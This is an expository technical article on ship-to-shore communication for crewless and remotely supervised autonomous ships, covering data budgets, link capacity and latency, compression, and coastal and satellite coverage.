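# Ship-to-shore communication limits on autonomous ships in the open ocean

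## Supervising a crewless ship from shore

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. This definition comes from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, wrote for cargo ships and which is so far voluntary. The definition can cover both a fully crewed ore carrier that software steers for part of the voyage and a container ship with nobody aboard. In both cases, machines or people elsewhere do work that seafarers on board would otherwise do.

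Navigation is the most important part of that work. An onboard autonomous navigation system can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions. It typically combines radar, cameras, satellite positioning and the position reports of nearby ships to estimate where everything is heading, then sets a course and speed. Eventually, the ship meets conditions outside those specified, or a sensor fails, and a person has to decide what to do. On a crewless ship, that person is a remote operator in a remote operations centre (ROC), a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions.

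Whether a ship has people aboard is separate from how autonomous it is. *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators*, guidance from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, covers "remotely operated unmanned vessels", which carry no people, are operated from elsewhere, and may have hardly any autonomy. The mode of operation (who or what performs each function at a given time) can also change during a voyage. A crew might take a ship out of port and leave by boat, the onboard system might run the ocean passage, and an operator ashore might handle the approach to the destination port. In every mode, a human master remains responsible for the ship, even when working from an office.

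Few ships are fully crewless or remotely operated so far, but the number of successful trials is growing, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness gives two Norwegian examples from July 2026. Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed, has no crew on board. The electric cargo vessel Marit was designed to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but still sails with two people while it awaits final approval.

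### Monitoring, intervening and steering

People ashore may monitor a ship at sea, intervene as supervisors, or steer it directly by remote control. These jobs have very different requirements for the radio link.

In monitoring, the ship sends measurements that the operator uses to track its condition. In the research project that Krogness describes, the shore crew's screens normally show only the most critical information from each ship, so that one crew can watch several, and the crew receives an alert when a ship has a problem. A similar arrangement is already in commercial use on smaller craft. Haagensen (2026), an executive of the survey company Ocean Infinity, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* that several of the company's uncrewed coastal surveillance vessels in the Middle East can work at the same time under a single control centre.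 If the reports from a monitored ship stop for ten minutes, the operator cannot follow its condition during that time, but the ship carries on as before.

In supervisory intervention, the operator makes a decision and the ship carries it out. Suppose a storm is forming across the track of a ship bound from Rotterdam to New York. The onboard system plans a more southerly route and sends it ashore, where the master approves, changes or rejects it. The message is little more than a list of positions, and a reply within the hour may be soon enough. Crewless ships cannot easily do without this kind of intervention, because under IMO's code the navigation system should not be able to use a changed voyage plan until the master checks and approves it.

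In direct remote steering, the operator gives helm and engine orders from moment to moment while watching the ship's cameras and radar. An operator might do this when the ship is closing on a cluster of fishing boats whose movements the onboard system cannot interpret. The operator slows the ship, turns a little, sees how the boats and the ship respond, and turns again. The shore crew needs a much fuller picture for this. In the Norwegian project, when a ship is in difficulty, the screens switch to the overview that operators already have of Reach Remote 1. If several ships get into difficulty together, a second crew has to take over some of them, so operators can run short as well as link capacity. IMO's standard is that the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple and should let a person take control immediately. A slow or broken link hinders immediate control.

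Whether a ship's connection in mid-ocean is good enough therefore depends on which of these jobs it is for.

### What makes a link good or bad

Capacity is the data rate a link can provide to one ship, in bits per second. The ship-to-shore and shore-to-ship rates usually differ. The ship-to-shore rate tends to matter more for supervision, because it carries the camera and radar data, while helm orders sent to the ship contain very little data.

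Latency is the delay in sending data over a link, measured either one way or as a round trip, and the two measures are easy to confuse. An operator watching the ship's camera sees the sea with a lag of at least the one-way delay. After ordering a turn, the operator won't see the bow move for at least the round-trip delay plus the time the ship takes to respond to its rudder.

Availability is the share of time that the link meets its stated capacity and latency. Coverage is the area where the link works at all. A ship well inside a network's coverage can still have poor availability, for instance because its own funnel blocks the antenna on some headings.

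An availability figure is nearly meaningless without the capacity and latency it assumes, because a link can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Design and Experiment of Satellite-Terrestrial Integrated Gateway with Dynamic Traffic Steering Capabilities* reports a sea trial of a terminal using LTE, the 4G mobile standard. Latency was 200 milliseconds or less on 98% of the route, but the ship-to-shore rate reached 1 megabit per second on only 85% of it. The link was therefore adequate on 98% of the route for an operator who needs short messages to arrive promptly, but on 85% for one who needs a modest video stream. For an operator who needs both at once, the figure is between 83% and 85%, depending on how much the bad stretches overlap. These shares of the route equal shares of time only if the ship keeps a steady speed.

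A link can also have high capacity but a long delay. The same researchers measured a round trip of more than 610 milliseconds through a GEO satellite, which stays fixed in the sky about 36,000 km above the equator. Most of that delay is the signal's travel time, which extra capacity does not shorten. Such a link could carry several sharp video feeds at once, but the images would be about a third of a second old on arrival.

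Availability also doesn't show how long each gap lasts. On a ten-day crossing, 99% availability leaves 2.4 hours without an adequate link. If that time is split into 144 one-minute gaps spread over the voyage, it might only be a nuisance to somebody monitoring the ship. A single 2.4-hour gap is more serious, even though the availability is the same.

### How distance changes the link

Near the coast, a ship can use the same mobile networks as a phone on land. These networks do not reach far out to sea because operators cannot install base stations far offshore (Alqurashi, Trichili and colleagues, 2022, *Maritime Communications*). Their range depends heavily on the radio frequency. Lindenbergs, Muehleisen and colleagues (2023), in *Seamless 5G Multi-Hop Connectivity Architecture and Trials for Maritime Applications*, measured it on a ferry route between Helsinki and Tallinn. The signal from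 a 5G station at 3.5 GHz held up to 8.1 km from the shore and then weakened rapidly, while the signal from a 4G station at 700 MHz held up to about 46 km. For 5G at 700 MHz, they give a technical limit of 35 km, however strong the signal, and they concluded that stations on both shores would still leave a gap in coverage in the middle of the crossing.

Companies that sell commercial services for ships claim similar distances. The satellite company Inmarsat offers a coastal LTE service that works up to 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) out, according to OE Digital's *Orchestrating Offshore Vessel Connectivity with Fleet Reach*. As a rule of thumb, ordinary mobile coverage ends between 10 and 50 km from land, or nearer for the fastest 5G bands.

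Networks built for the sea can reach farther. One that China Mobile and Huawei built off Fujian province extends 50 km offshore, according to GSMA's *New maritime 5G network set to generate 100 million yuan in revenue*. South Korea has a dedicated maritime LTE network of 263 coastal sites. In a December 2019 test, it delivered more than 10 megabits per second up to 100 km offshore, according to Asia Business Daily's *LTE-M, Nationwide Coastal Waters Trial Underway*. Alqurashi and colleagues report that the base stations in the Korean tests stood on high ground, which explains the long range.

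Height matters because the Earth is round and most radio links need a nearly straight path. From an antenna at height h, the line that just grazes the sea touches it at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the radius of the Earth. With R at 6,371 km this comes to 3.57√h, for a distance in kilometres and a height in metres. The air bends radio waves slightly downwards, so they follow the curve a little further than light would. Engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as one-third larger than it is, which multiplies the distance by √(4/3) and raises the factor from 3.57 to 4.12. Two antennas lose sight of each other when their grazing points no longer meet, so the two distances add up:

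d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the radio horizon in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights in metres. For a ship antenna 40 m above the water and a shore antenna at 100 m, the square roots are 6.32 and 10, their sum is 16.32, and d is about 67 km, or 36 nautical miles.

Range increases only with the square root of antenna height, so extra height adds little. Doubling the shore antenna's height to 200 m adds only 17 km. Reaching 100 km with the same ship requires a shore antenna at about 320 m, which means placing it on a hill rather than a mast. Reaching 1,000 km would require an antenna about 56 km high.

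The horizon is not a sharp limit on radio range. For planning the reach of coast stations on marine VHF, the very-high-frequency radio that ships use every day, IMO has a formula that allows a somewhat longer range. The International Hydrographic Organization's *Definitions of Sea Areas A1, A2, A3 and A4* gives it as 2.5(√H + √h) nautical miles, or 76 km for the two antennas above. But the rule assumes that the ship's antenna is only 4 m up, which reduces the range from a 100 m station to 56 km. Many links also fail well before the horizon. The 3.5 GHz signal off Helsinki faded at 8 km, a distance at which two antennas just 1 m above the water would still be in line of sight.

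A ship heading out to sea usually loses mobile coverage first and line-of-sight radio some tens of kilometres later. Losing the mobile network matters more to a shore operator who relies on video, because marine VHF carries little more than voice, short texts and the automatic position reports that ships broadcast to one another. Radio at lower frequencies can reflect off the upper atmosphere and travel hundreds of kilometres, but Alqurashi and colleagues also class it as a basic service.

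A ship's link to shore changes in steps, all within the first hundred kilometres or so from land. Beyond that, the ship depends on satellites for any substantial communication, and further distance from land makes little difference to the link. A signal travels at least 72,000 km up to a GEO satellite and back down, so another 1,000 km of sea matters little. A ship 300 km west of Ireland and a ship in the middle of the Atlantic may well use the same satellite and the same terminal, and get much the same service.

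### Help is further away too

Distance also delays physical help, and unlike its effect on radio, this delay does not level off. Tugs, repair crews and rescuers start from land or from other ships, so they generally take longer to reach a ship further out. A blocked fuel filter, which an engineer on board could clear on the spot, might leave a crewless ship drifting until somebody reaches it, and a tug making 12 knots covers only about 530 km a day. Even a perfect link would not help much, because the operator would know exactly what was wrong but have nobody on board to fix it.

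The open ocean gives a ship plenty of room and usually little traffic, although it is also where the ship has the fewest ways to reach the shore. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports a plan to leave the bridge of a very large ore carrier empty under specific low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. It describes this as the form of autonomous shipping that the industry widely considers most realistic in the near term. The developers evidently regard mid-ocean as the easier place to navigate without a watch on the bridge. Crew would presumably remain elsewhere on the ship, so somebody should still be available for manual work such as clearing a filter.

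That makes it doubtful that everything gets harder with distance. In *Autonomy Offshore*, Reiner (2026) calls a large cargo ship crossing an ocean without a crew a longer-term regulatory and technical challenge. This is probably right, but it leaves open where the technical difficulty lies. Satellite links may carry too little data, be too slow for steering, or fail too often or for too long. Or the links may now be good enough, and the difficulty may be that anyone sent to the ship takes days to arrive. Which of these problems limits crewless ocean voyages now?

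## What the shore operator needs to receive

Whether a satellite link carries enough data depends on how much the operator ashore needs. Engineers calculate this with a data budget. They list the data streams the ship could send, estimate a rate for each, and add up the rates of those a task requires. Rates here are in kilobits per second (kbps, thousands of bits) or megabits per second (Mbps, millions of bits). File sizes are in bytes of eight bits each.

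According to *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025), the display ashore must show the ship's surroundings, its sensor data, the state of its equipment, the path it proposes to take and how well the system is performing. The data rates these items require range from a few kilobits per second to thousands of times that.

### The streams and their sizes

Position, speed, engine temperatures and tank levels need little bandwidth. *Evaluation of ship to shore communication links* (Rødseth and Kvamstad, 2012) allowed 32 kbps for such telemetry on an unmanned merchant ship, enough for about 5,000 16-bit values every 2.5 seconds. *Integrated Satellite–Terrestrial Connectivity for Autonomous Ships* (Höyhtyä and Martio, 2020) put machinery sensors at under 10 kbps. Alarms are short messages that add almost nothing to the total, although they may matter more than the rest of the data.

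The tracks of other ships come from the position reports they broadcast through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). A ship under way sends one every 2 to 10 seconds, according to *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (2023). AIS uses two radio channels, each at 9,600 bits per second (*Vessels Cybersecurity*, 2020), so a ship that relayed every message it received would send at most 19.2 kbps. In mid-ocean, with few ships in range, it would send a small fraction of that.

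Radar still dominates navigation and collision avoidance at sea, because cameras and lidar cannot match its range (*ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025) makes this point when explaining why a ship simulator needs a radar model). Rødseth and Kvamstad assumed that the operator may need one radar image of 1,024 by 1,240 pixels every 30 seconds, at 2 bits per pixel after compression:

1,024 × 1,240 × 2 / 30 ≈ 85,000 bits per second

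They list the stream at 75 kbps, slightly less than their own assumptions require. Höyhtyä and Martio allow 100 kbps for radar and AIS together.

Pictures require far more data than telemetry. A single still of 500 kilobytes (kB) holds 4 million bits, as much as two minutes of telemetry. Höyhtyä and Martio estimate that live high-definition video needs 0.2 to 10 Mbps, at 2 to 25 frames per second. In *Exploring the Dynamics of Data Transmission in 5G Networks*, Smirnov and Tomforde (2024) tried 2 Mbps and 6 Mbps streams from a remote-controlled test ferry moving at speed in the Bay of Kiel.

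In the open ocean, the operator can probably do without lidar data. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. It is most useful for precise distances at close range, as in docking, and a ship in mid-ocean normally has nothing close to it. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reports that lidar produces 78.3% of all sensor data on a typical autonomous road vehicle and cameras 18%. It gives a data rate of 277 Mbps for a lidar with 64 beams. *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks* (2026) cites only 45.6 Mbps for the same number of beams, so the rate evidently depends on the sensor's settings and data format. The Kiel researchers assumed 10 Mbps for each lidar they modelled.

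The last stream is speech, which the ship must relay in both directions so that the operator can hear and answer VHF radio calls from other ships. Bureau Veritas (2022), a classification society that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them, estimates that live audio between a mobile device on board and the shore needs 30 kbps. Its estimate for audio with high-definition video is 280 kbps, about a tenth of what Rødseth and Kvamstad set aside for video. Video at that rate may be good enough for discussing a leaking pump, but it might not show a small boat two miles away.

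| Stream | Direction | Data rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, machinery status, alarms | Ship to shore | 10–32 kbps | Höyhtyä and Martio; Rødseth and Kvamstad |
| AIS tracks | Ship to shore | Up to 19 kbps | Channel rate in *Vessels Cybersecurity* |
| Radar picture | Ship to shore | 75–100 kbps | Rødseth and Kvamstad; Höyhtyä and Martio (with AIS) |
| One 500 kB still every 10 minutes | Ship to shore | 7 kbps on average | Calculation |
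| Live video, per camera | Ship to shore | 0.2–10 Mbps | Höyhtyä and Martio |
| Lidar, per sensor | Ship to shore | 2–10 Mbps | Höyhtyä and Martio; Smirnov and Tomforde |
| Voice relay | Both ways | 30 kbps | Bureau Veritas |
| Commands | Shore to ship | 1–10 kbps | Höyhtyä and Martio |

Monitoring requires telemetry and perhaps AIS, which together need about 50 kbps at most. Supervisory intervention adds the radar picture, voice and an occasional still, bringing the total to roughly 170 kbps. Direct steering adds live video, and the total then depends almost entirely on how many cameras the operator watches and how sharp the pictures are. One good view needs about 3 Mbps, and several can need ten times that. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) sets out the ISO vocabulary for these centres, which also separates strategic instructions to a whole fleet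 from tactical ones to a single ship. Both are short messages, so the distinction hardly affects the bandwidth required.

Nearly all of this data comes from the ship's sensors, so it travels from ship to shore. With one 3 Mbps video stream running, the ship sends more than a thousand times as much data as it receives. A voice call at the same time lowers that ratio to about a hundred. The shore sometimes sends larger files, such as chart and software updates, but these can wait until the link is less busy.

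A shore operator relies on data sent from the ship, but public networks mostly carry data the other way, to people watching films and loading web pages. In the Kiel simulations, the 5G network delivered about three times as much data to the ship as from it. Researchers at SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime concluded in *Considerations on data capacity in 5G networks for MASS vessel communication* (2025) that public 5G networks lack the ship-to-shore capacity that remote control requires. An advertised speed is usually the download speed, so it is a poor guide to whether an operator can steer a ship over the link. This is also true of satellite services.

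### MUNIN's three service levels

Rødseth and Kvamstad drew up their budget for MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), a three-year European research project that began in September 2012. The budget is now out of date, but it shows how engineers arrive at such numbers and how much they rely on judgement.

They began with categories from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which place remote control among the services that tolerate neither errors nor delays of more than a fraction of a second. Because a ship responds slowly, they relaxed the limit to a delay of a few seconds in the usual case and left anything faster to the onboard system. For the command stream, they started from an ITU estimate that an unmanned aircraft in flight needs up to about 15 kbps, and settled on 2 kbps because a ship's situation changes much more slowly. For video, they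 found figures of about 400 kbps for a video conference and 2 to 4 Mbps for high-definition film, and chose 3 Mbps so that the operator could have one good channel and at least one poorer one. They wrote that the numbers came from experience and estimates rather than very accurate analysis.

Commands, telemetry, radar and video add up to 3,109 kbps. The normal service was set at up to 4 Mbps, which leaves some spare capacity for extra telemetry. Without video, the total is 109 kbps. The backup service was set at 128 kbps, which leaves 19 kbps for still pictures. At that rate, a 500 kB picture takes about three and a half minutes to send. If every other stream pauses, it takes 31 seconds.

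The rendezvous service connects the ship to a boarding team within about 2 km, not to the shore, and needs only 2 kbps. If both satellite links have failed and someone has to board, the team must be able to read the ship's speed and heading and give it simple orders. Rødseth and Kvamstad called for the highest reliability for this service and a one-way latency of 50 milliseconds, compared with 1 second for commands from shore. They suggested carrying it over AIS or digital VHF radio.

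The three levels are based on what people can still do as communications get worse. At 4 Mbps, an operator can steer while watching live video. At 128 kbps, the operator keeps control of all important functions but sees still images and radar images. At 2 kbps, only a person near the ship can guide it. The system also uses the levels as thresholds. When a link can no longer deliver its level, the system notifies both the operator and the onboard controller that full communication is lost.

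The 4 Mbps figure is therefore a peak. Rødseth and Kvamstad expected the ship to need much less while the onboard system was navigating, and thought an operator could often postpone an intervention until capacity became available. They gave video the lowest reliability rating of any stream, reasoning that basic control of the ship normally works without it.

### How the estimates have changed since

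Recent requirements for monitoring are about as modest as MUNIN's. ADMO's *Roadmap to Digital Maritime Operations* (2025), from a Finnish project on mobile networks for shipping, reports on an April 2024 workshop. The participants said remote monitoring needs a data rate at the kilobit level and has no strict latency limit. For remote operation, including navigation, ADMO suggests about 10 Mbps and an end-to-end latency below one second.

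MUNIN's latency limits, 2.5 seconds for video and 1 second for remote control, are also still in use. *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel, 2025) assesses a harbour trial against a classification society's limits, which have the same two values.

Video requirements have grown. Smirnov and Tomforde tested whether a 5G network could carry 50 Mbps from a ferry, enough for six to eight good video streams and at least one lidar feed. For road vehicles, *SEG-JPEG* (2026) reports that remote driving trials with H.264, the most common video compression standard, typically require at least 20 Mbps for safe control.

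None of these larger figures comes from the open ocean. The Kiel ferry was docking, ADMO's measurements were made in an archipelago, and a car may be a second away from a pedestrian. An operator watching one fishing boat in mid-ocean needs fewer cameras than a ferry captain approaching a pier, so MUNIN's 4 Mbps may still be a reasonable peak for an ocean passage, and 10 Mbps may be a comfortable one. But MUNIN's figure came from rough estimates and ADMO's from stakeholder discussions. Neither is based on the kind of experiment needed to find the real minimum, in which operators would work with steadily poorer pictures until they began to make mistakes.

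### From one ship to ten

A ship that transmits continuously at 4 Mbps sends about 43 gigabytes (GB) a day, compared with about 1.4 GB at 128 kbps. A centre that supervises ten ships receives 432 GB a day at the higher rate and about 14 GB at the lower.

Cost was once enough to rule out the larger figure. Maritime Reporter (2015) predicted that a drone ship would need a dedicated 4 Mbps in each direction, at a cost of $60,000 to $80,000 per ship per month. Connecting ten ships would have cost at least $7.2 million a year, and the shore-to-ship half of the capacity would have gone almost unused.

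But the ships do not all need to send video at once. If each ship uses the 4 Mbps service for one hour a day and 128 kbps for the other 23, it sends about 3.1 GB a day. Ten ships send 31 GB, a fourteenth of the total for continuous video. If the video hours fall at random, no ship is using video 65% of the time and exactly one is using it 28% of the time. Three or more use it at once for only about ten minutes a day. Capacity for two video streams, plus 128 kbps for each of the other eight ships, comes to about 9 Mbps instead of 40.

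Rødseth and Kvamstad used similar reasoning when they argued that demand from many unmanned ships would average out. This holds only if the ships get into trouble independently. A storm over half the fleet, or a faulty software update on all ten ships, would require the affected ships to send video at the same time. The shortage would then probably be in satellite capacity, which ships in the same area share, because the shore centre can rent a fast connection on land. Reitz (2025), in *Optimizing Satellite Communication for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Monitoring*, expects such congestion first in crowded waters like the English Channel and the Strait of Singapore.

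Ten ships is also more than some centres supervise today. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that Massterly, a company that operates ships from shore, has for the first time supervised three vessels at once from its remote operations centre.

### Making the pictures smaller

Video uses the most bandwidth, so compressing it brings the largest saving. A compressor, or codec, occasionally sends a complete frame, called a keyframe, and between keyframes sends only what has moved or changed. In Höyhtyä and Martio's upper figures, 3-megabyte (MB) frames at 25 per second amount to 600 Mbps, which compression reduces to 10 Mbps, a factor of 60.

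Sending fewer frames per second saves more bandwidth. At 2 frames per second, a ship closing at 30 knots gets about 8 metres closer between frames. This hardly matters when the ship is several miles away, but it would matter a great deal alongside a pier.

Newer codecs compress the same picture into fewer bits but take longer to do it. Smirnov and Tomforde timed several on one minute of high-definition video. H.264 took 6.8 seconds and its successor, H.265, took 39.5 seconds. AV1, the newest, gave the best picture but took 202 seconds, and VP9 took 361 seconds, so both were too slow for live video in this test. A graphics processor cut the time to under 4 seconds for H.265 and under 3 for H.264. The team chose H.264, mainly because their browser-based control display could not show H.265. These timings are from early 2024, and newer hardware can also speed up AV1.

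Sending fewer keyframes also saves data, but the picture may stay damaged for longer after a lost packet because the decoder has to wait for a complete frame. According to *SEG-JPEG*, very heavy compression introduces distortions that can make the image useless to the operator.

In region-of-interest coding, software picks out the parts of the picture that matter, such as a vessel or a buoy, and sends them in high quality, while the rest gets fewer bits. *Region of Interest Coding for Aerial Surveillance Video Using AVC & HEVC* (2018) reports full high-definition video of reasonable quality at 30 frames per second and 0.7 to 1.0 Mbps. The system sends only moving objects and newly visible ground, and rebuilds the rest of the scene from earlier frames by correcting for the camera's movement. Replacing H.264 with H.265 in this system reduced the bit rate by a further 32% on average, compared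 with 12 to 30% for ordinary video of the same scenes.

On those figures, MUNIN's 3 Mbps would shrink to a third or less. Video of the sea is harder to compress, however, because waves, unlike fields and roads, move and glitter all the time, so much of the picture changes in every frame. *Fast Region of Interest Proposals on Maritime UAVs* (2023), a study of drones over water, found that classical methods of picking out regions of interest performed poorly because of waves and sun reflections, while modern ones were too slow. It proposes a faster method, but the savings from aerial video over land are still an optimistic estimate for ships.

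### Sending findings instead of pictures

The ship can also interpret the picture on board and send only the result. *Towards Certifiable Autonomous Local Public Transport on Waterways* (Schümann, 2025) describes how software on the MS Wavelab, the Kiel test ferry, finds objects in the camera images, estimates their bearing and distance, and merges them with radar, AIS, lidar and chart data into a single list of targets. In preliminary measurements, merging took about 80 milliseconds.

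A list of targets needs little bandwidth. If each target takes 100 bytes for its position, course, speed, type and a measure of confidence, and the ship reports 50 targets every 10 seconds, the stream is 50 × 100 × 8 / 10 = 4,000 bits per second, or 4 kbps. One 3 Mbps video stream uses 750 times as much.

Reporting only exceptions reduces the routine data too. If an engine temperature has stayed at 80 degrees for an hour, the operator learns nothing from another thousand readings. Reitz proposes judging a monitoring link by the "age of incorrect information", which is how long the operator's information about the ship has been wrong by more than a set tolerance. If a ship has held its course for six hours without reporting, the operator's information is six hours old, but the age of incorrect information is still zero. If the ship turned ten minutes ago and the message got lost, the age of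 incorrect information is ten minutes.

To keep this number low, the ship stores the last value it sent and transmits again only when the new value differs by more than a threshold. Suppose 1% of MUNIN's 5,000 values change by more than the threshold in each 2.5-second interval, and each report takes 32 bits instead of 16 because it must include a label identifying the value. The telemetry stream then falls from 32 kbps to 50 × 32 / 2.5 = 640 bits per second, a fiftieth of the original rate. Reitz cites an analysis of AIS messages received by satellite, based on real ship distributions, in which sending only on a change of status gave substantially more accurate tracking. He gives no figure for the data saved, and his own proposal has not yet been tried on a ship.

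With exception reporting alone, the shore operator cannot tell a ship with nothing to report from one whose link has failed. A regular "still here" message solves this. At 100 bytes a minute, it uses only 13 bits per second, or 144 kB a day, so there is no good reason to leave it out.

### Putting alarms and commands first

Ranking the data does not reduce its volume, but it decides what waits. Rødseth and Kvamstad give the time for a message to arrive as

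t = L + 8m / c

where L is the latency of the link, m is the message size in bytes and c is the capacity in bits per second. On a 128 kbps link, a 200-byte alarm adds 8 × 200 / 128,000 seconds to the latency, or about a hundredth of a second. If the alarm has to queue behind a 500 kB picture, it adds up to 31 seconds. The sender therefore has to cut the picture into small packets and let the alarm go between them.

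The transport protocol also affects how quickly an alarm reaches shore. TCP, which carries most web traffic, delivers everything in order. If one packet goes missing, everything behind it in that connection waits until the packet arrives or the system gives up on it. An alarm sent in the same TCP connection as the video could get stuck behind a lost piece of video, even if the ship ranks the alarm highest. Smirnov and Tomforde saw much longer delays with TCP than with the simpler UDP on a congested simulated network.

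Bokern and colleagues tested a boat with four cameras in a harbour, using a system that did not yet prioritise messages. The video lost 3 to 5% of its packets on one company's 5G network and 15 to 24% on another's 4G network. When a second control station joined on 4G, the boat's control connection failed completely. The researchers concluded that the system needed message prioritisation, which classification societies already ask for in their guidelines. The trial does not show how much prioritisation would have helped, and it may not be enough on a link that loses nearly a quarter of its packets.

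Routine files are easier to send. ISO's *Ships and marine technology*, a standard for non-urgent ship-to-shore data, covers prioritising and compressing data, removing duplicates, and resuming a transfer after the link breaks. The ship can then send a day's engine log using whatever capacity remains after alarms, commands and pictures.

### Objects the ship failed to detect

Most of these savings depend on the ship's software selecting what to send to shore. If the software fails to detect a small wooden boat, the boat is missing from the target list, and the operator sees an empty sea. Exception reporting does not help, because the software has found no exception. Region-of-interest coding can make the boat even harder to see, because it lies in the part of the picture that gets the fewest bits. The operator can still check whether the ship responds sensibly to what it has detected, but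 can no longer check the detection itself.

An operator who receives the camera picture as well as the target list can catch boats that the onboard system misses. Suppose that the system misses one small boat in 50, and that an operator watching the picture would miss one in 5. If the two fail independently, both miss only one boat in 250. If the shore receives only the target list, one boat in 50 is missed. In practice, fog and glare hamper both people and software, so the improvement is less than fivefold, but the operator's check is probably still worth having.

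Onboard detection is not reliable enough to dismiss this worry. The Wavelab team trained its camera detector on 50,000 images, with about 300,000 marked objects in 32 classes. Schümann reports its accuracy as a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the real objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts if the box around it and the true box share at least half of their combined area. The detector scored 0.60 overall, 0.85 for seamarks and 0.37 for dredgers, which were rare in the training images. False alarms also lower the scores, so 0.60 does not mean that the detector misses 40% of all objects. The ferry also has radar and gets many chances to spot an object as it approaches. It is still worrying that the detector does worst on unusual objects, for which a human opinion would be most useful.

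AIS cannot fill the gap. It does not show small boats without transmitters or ships that have switched theirs off (*Role and Integration of Image Processing Systems in Maritime Target Tracking*, 2022).

The ship can send complete pictures on a fixed schedule that the detector cannot influence. A 500 kB picture every ten minutes averages 6.7 kbps, or 72 MB a day. One every minute averages 67 kbps and takes up half of MUNIN's backup link. At 15 knots a ship covers 4.6 km in ten minutes, so a small boat could come into view and pass close by between two pictures. Infrequent pictures are therefore better for auditing the detector over a voyage than for preventing a particular collision. A second, different detector ashore could also search the pictures, although compression may lower its accuracy.

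The raw radar picture is a stronger safeguard. It comes from a separate sensor, covers the whole horizon, and arrives every 30 seconds using 85 kbps. An operator may notice a faint echo that the tracking software has missed. However, radar is weakest at detecting small wooden or plastic boats, which the camera detector probably also has trouble detecting.

The ship can also report its uncertainty by sending doubtful detections along with the firm ones. Twenty doubtful contacts every 10 seconds, at 100 bytes each, need 1.6 kbps. A 10 kB cut-out of the picture for any one of them takes 0.6 seconds to send at 128 kbps. This uses little bandwidth and lets the operator settle the doubtful cases, but it cannot reveal an object that the detector missed entirely. The method in the maritime drone study could partly fill this gap. It looks for any unusual patch of water instead of a known type of object,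 because objects of interest at sea are often unknown in advance. The ship could send cut-outs of these patches ashore too.

Finally, the operator can ask for live video. Ten minutes at 3 Mbps uses 225 MB, which is manageable if requests are rare. But if a boat goes undetected, the operator has no reason to ask. Routine spot checks would avoid this problem. Two minutes of video every hour adds up to 1.1 GB a day, slightly less than a 128 kbps link can carry running continuously, but the ship needs a 3 Mbps link during those two minutes.

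A link of only 128 kbps can give the operator enough data to do some useful independent checking. If the ship reports machinery values only when they change (0.6 kbps) and sends a raw radar picture every 40 seconds instead of every 30 (63 kbps), a still image every ten minutes (7 kbps), a target list (4 kbps) and a voice channel (30 kbps), the total is about 105 kbps, which leaves some room for protocol overhead. An operator with this feed could not steer by eye, but would have some chance of noticing a boat that the ship's systems had missed.

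## Radio and satellite links from the coast to mid-ocean

A ship sailing from Rotterdam to New York is usually near a coast for its first day or so. It moves in and out of range of mobile networks and shore radio as it passes down the English Channel. Once it is past the Isles of Scilly, it depends on satellites for most of a week.

### Mobile networks along the coast

In port and for the first few kilometres out, the ship can use 4G and 5G. In *FjordLink*, Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel (2025) measured 5G and satellite connections on the MS Wavelab, the Kiel test ferry, over four months. They used two 5G routers on its mast and a dish for Starlink, the largest LEO satellite network. They tried to send 50 Mbps in each direction, enough for several sharp camera feeds. Every link reached that rate from shore to ship. In the other direction, the moving ferry averaged 49 Mbps over one company's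 5G network, 41 Mbps over another's and 36 Mbps over Starlink.

This is better than one would expect, since SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime concluded that public 5G networks lack the ship-to-shore capacity for remote control. But the Wavelab was a single ferry that probably had most of the upload capacity to itself. Several ships in the same port approach would have to share that capacity.

Some round trips also take far longer than average at the edge of 5G coverage. The median round trip on the moving ferry was 38 ms on the first 5G network, 41 ms on the second and 46 ms on Starlink. But the slowest 1% took at least 450 ms and 1,376 ms on the two 5G networks, compared with 82 ms on Starlink. In port, the slowest 1% on the 5G networks took at least 185 and 118 ms. Starlink was already the steadier link while the ferry was still in the fjord, so a ship that carries both should probably switch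 to Starlink well before it loses the 5G signal.

### VHF radio and its data channels

VHF radio from shore reaches ships up to about 25 nautical miles (46 km) from the coast, according to *Hybrid Satellite-Terrestrial Communication Networks for the Maritime Internet of Things* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2019). It carries very little data, and all ships within range share each AIS channel's 9,600 bits per second by taking turns in 2,250 slots a minute. The signal crosses 46 km in less than a fifth of a millisecond, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for a free slot.

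The VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), the successor to AIS, offers the same functions at a higher data rate. Alqurashi and colleagues note that it can also reach satellites through the same antenna. Its widest channels are 100 kHz and carry at most about 300 kbps, which the stations in the area share. That is enough for alarms, commands and target lists, and perhaps for one ship's radar picture, but not for live video.

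### What sets the capacity of a link

Every radio link has a maximum rate at which it can carry data without errors. Shannon's formula gives it as

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth of the channel in hertz, and S/N is the power of the received signal divided by the power of the noise. Ullah, Borgianni and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Starlink In-Flight Performance*, give the bandwidth of one Starlink channel as 62.5 MHz from the user to the satellite and 250 MHz in the other direction. If the signal is three times as strong as the noise, log₂(1 + 3) is 2, and the upload channel can carry at most 125 Mbps. A narrowband service with a 200 kHz channel and the same signal quality can carry 400 kbps.

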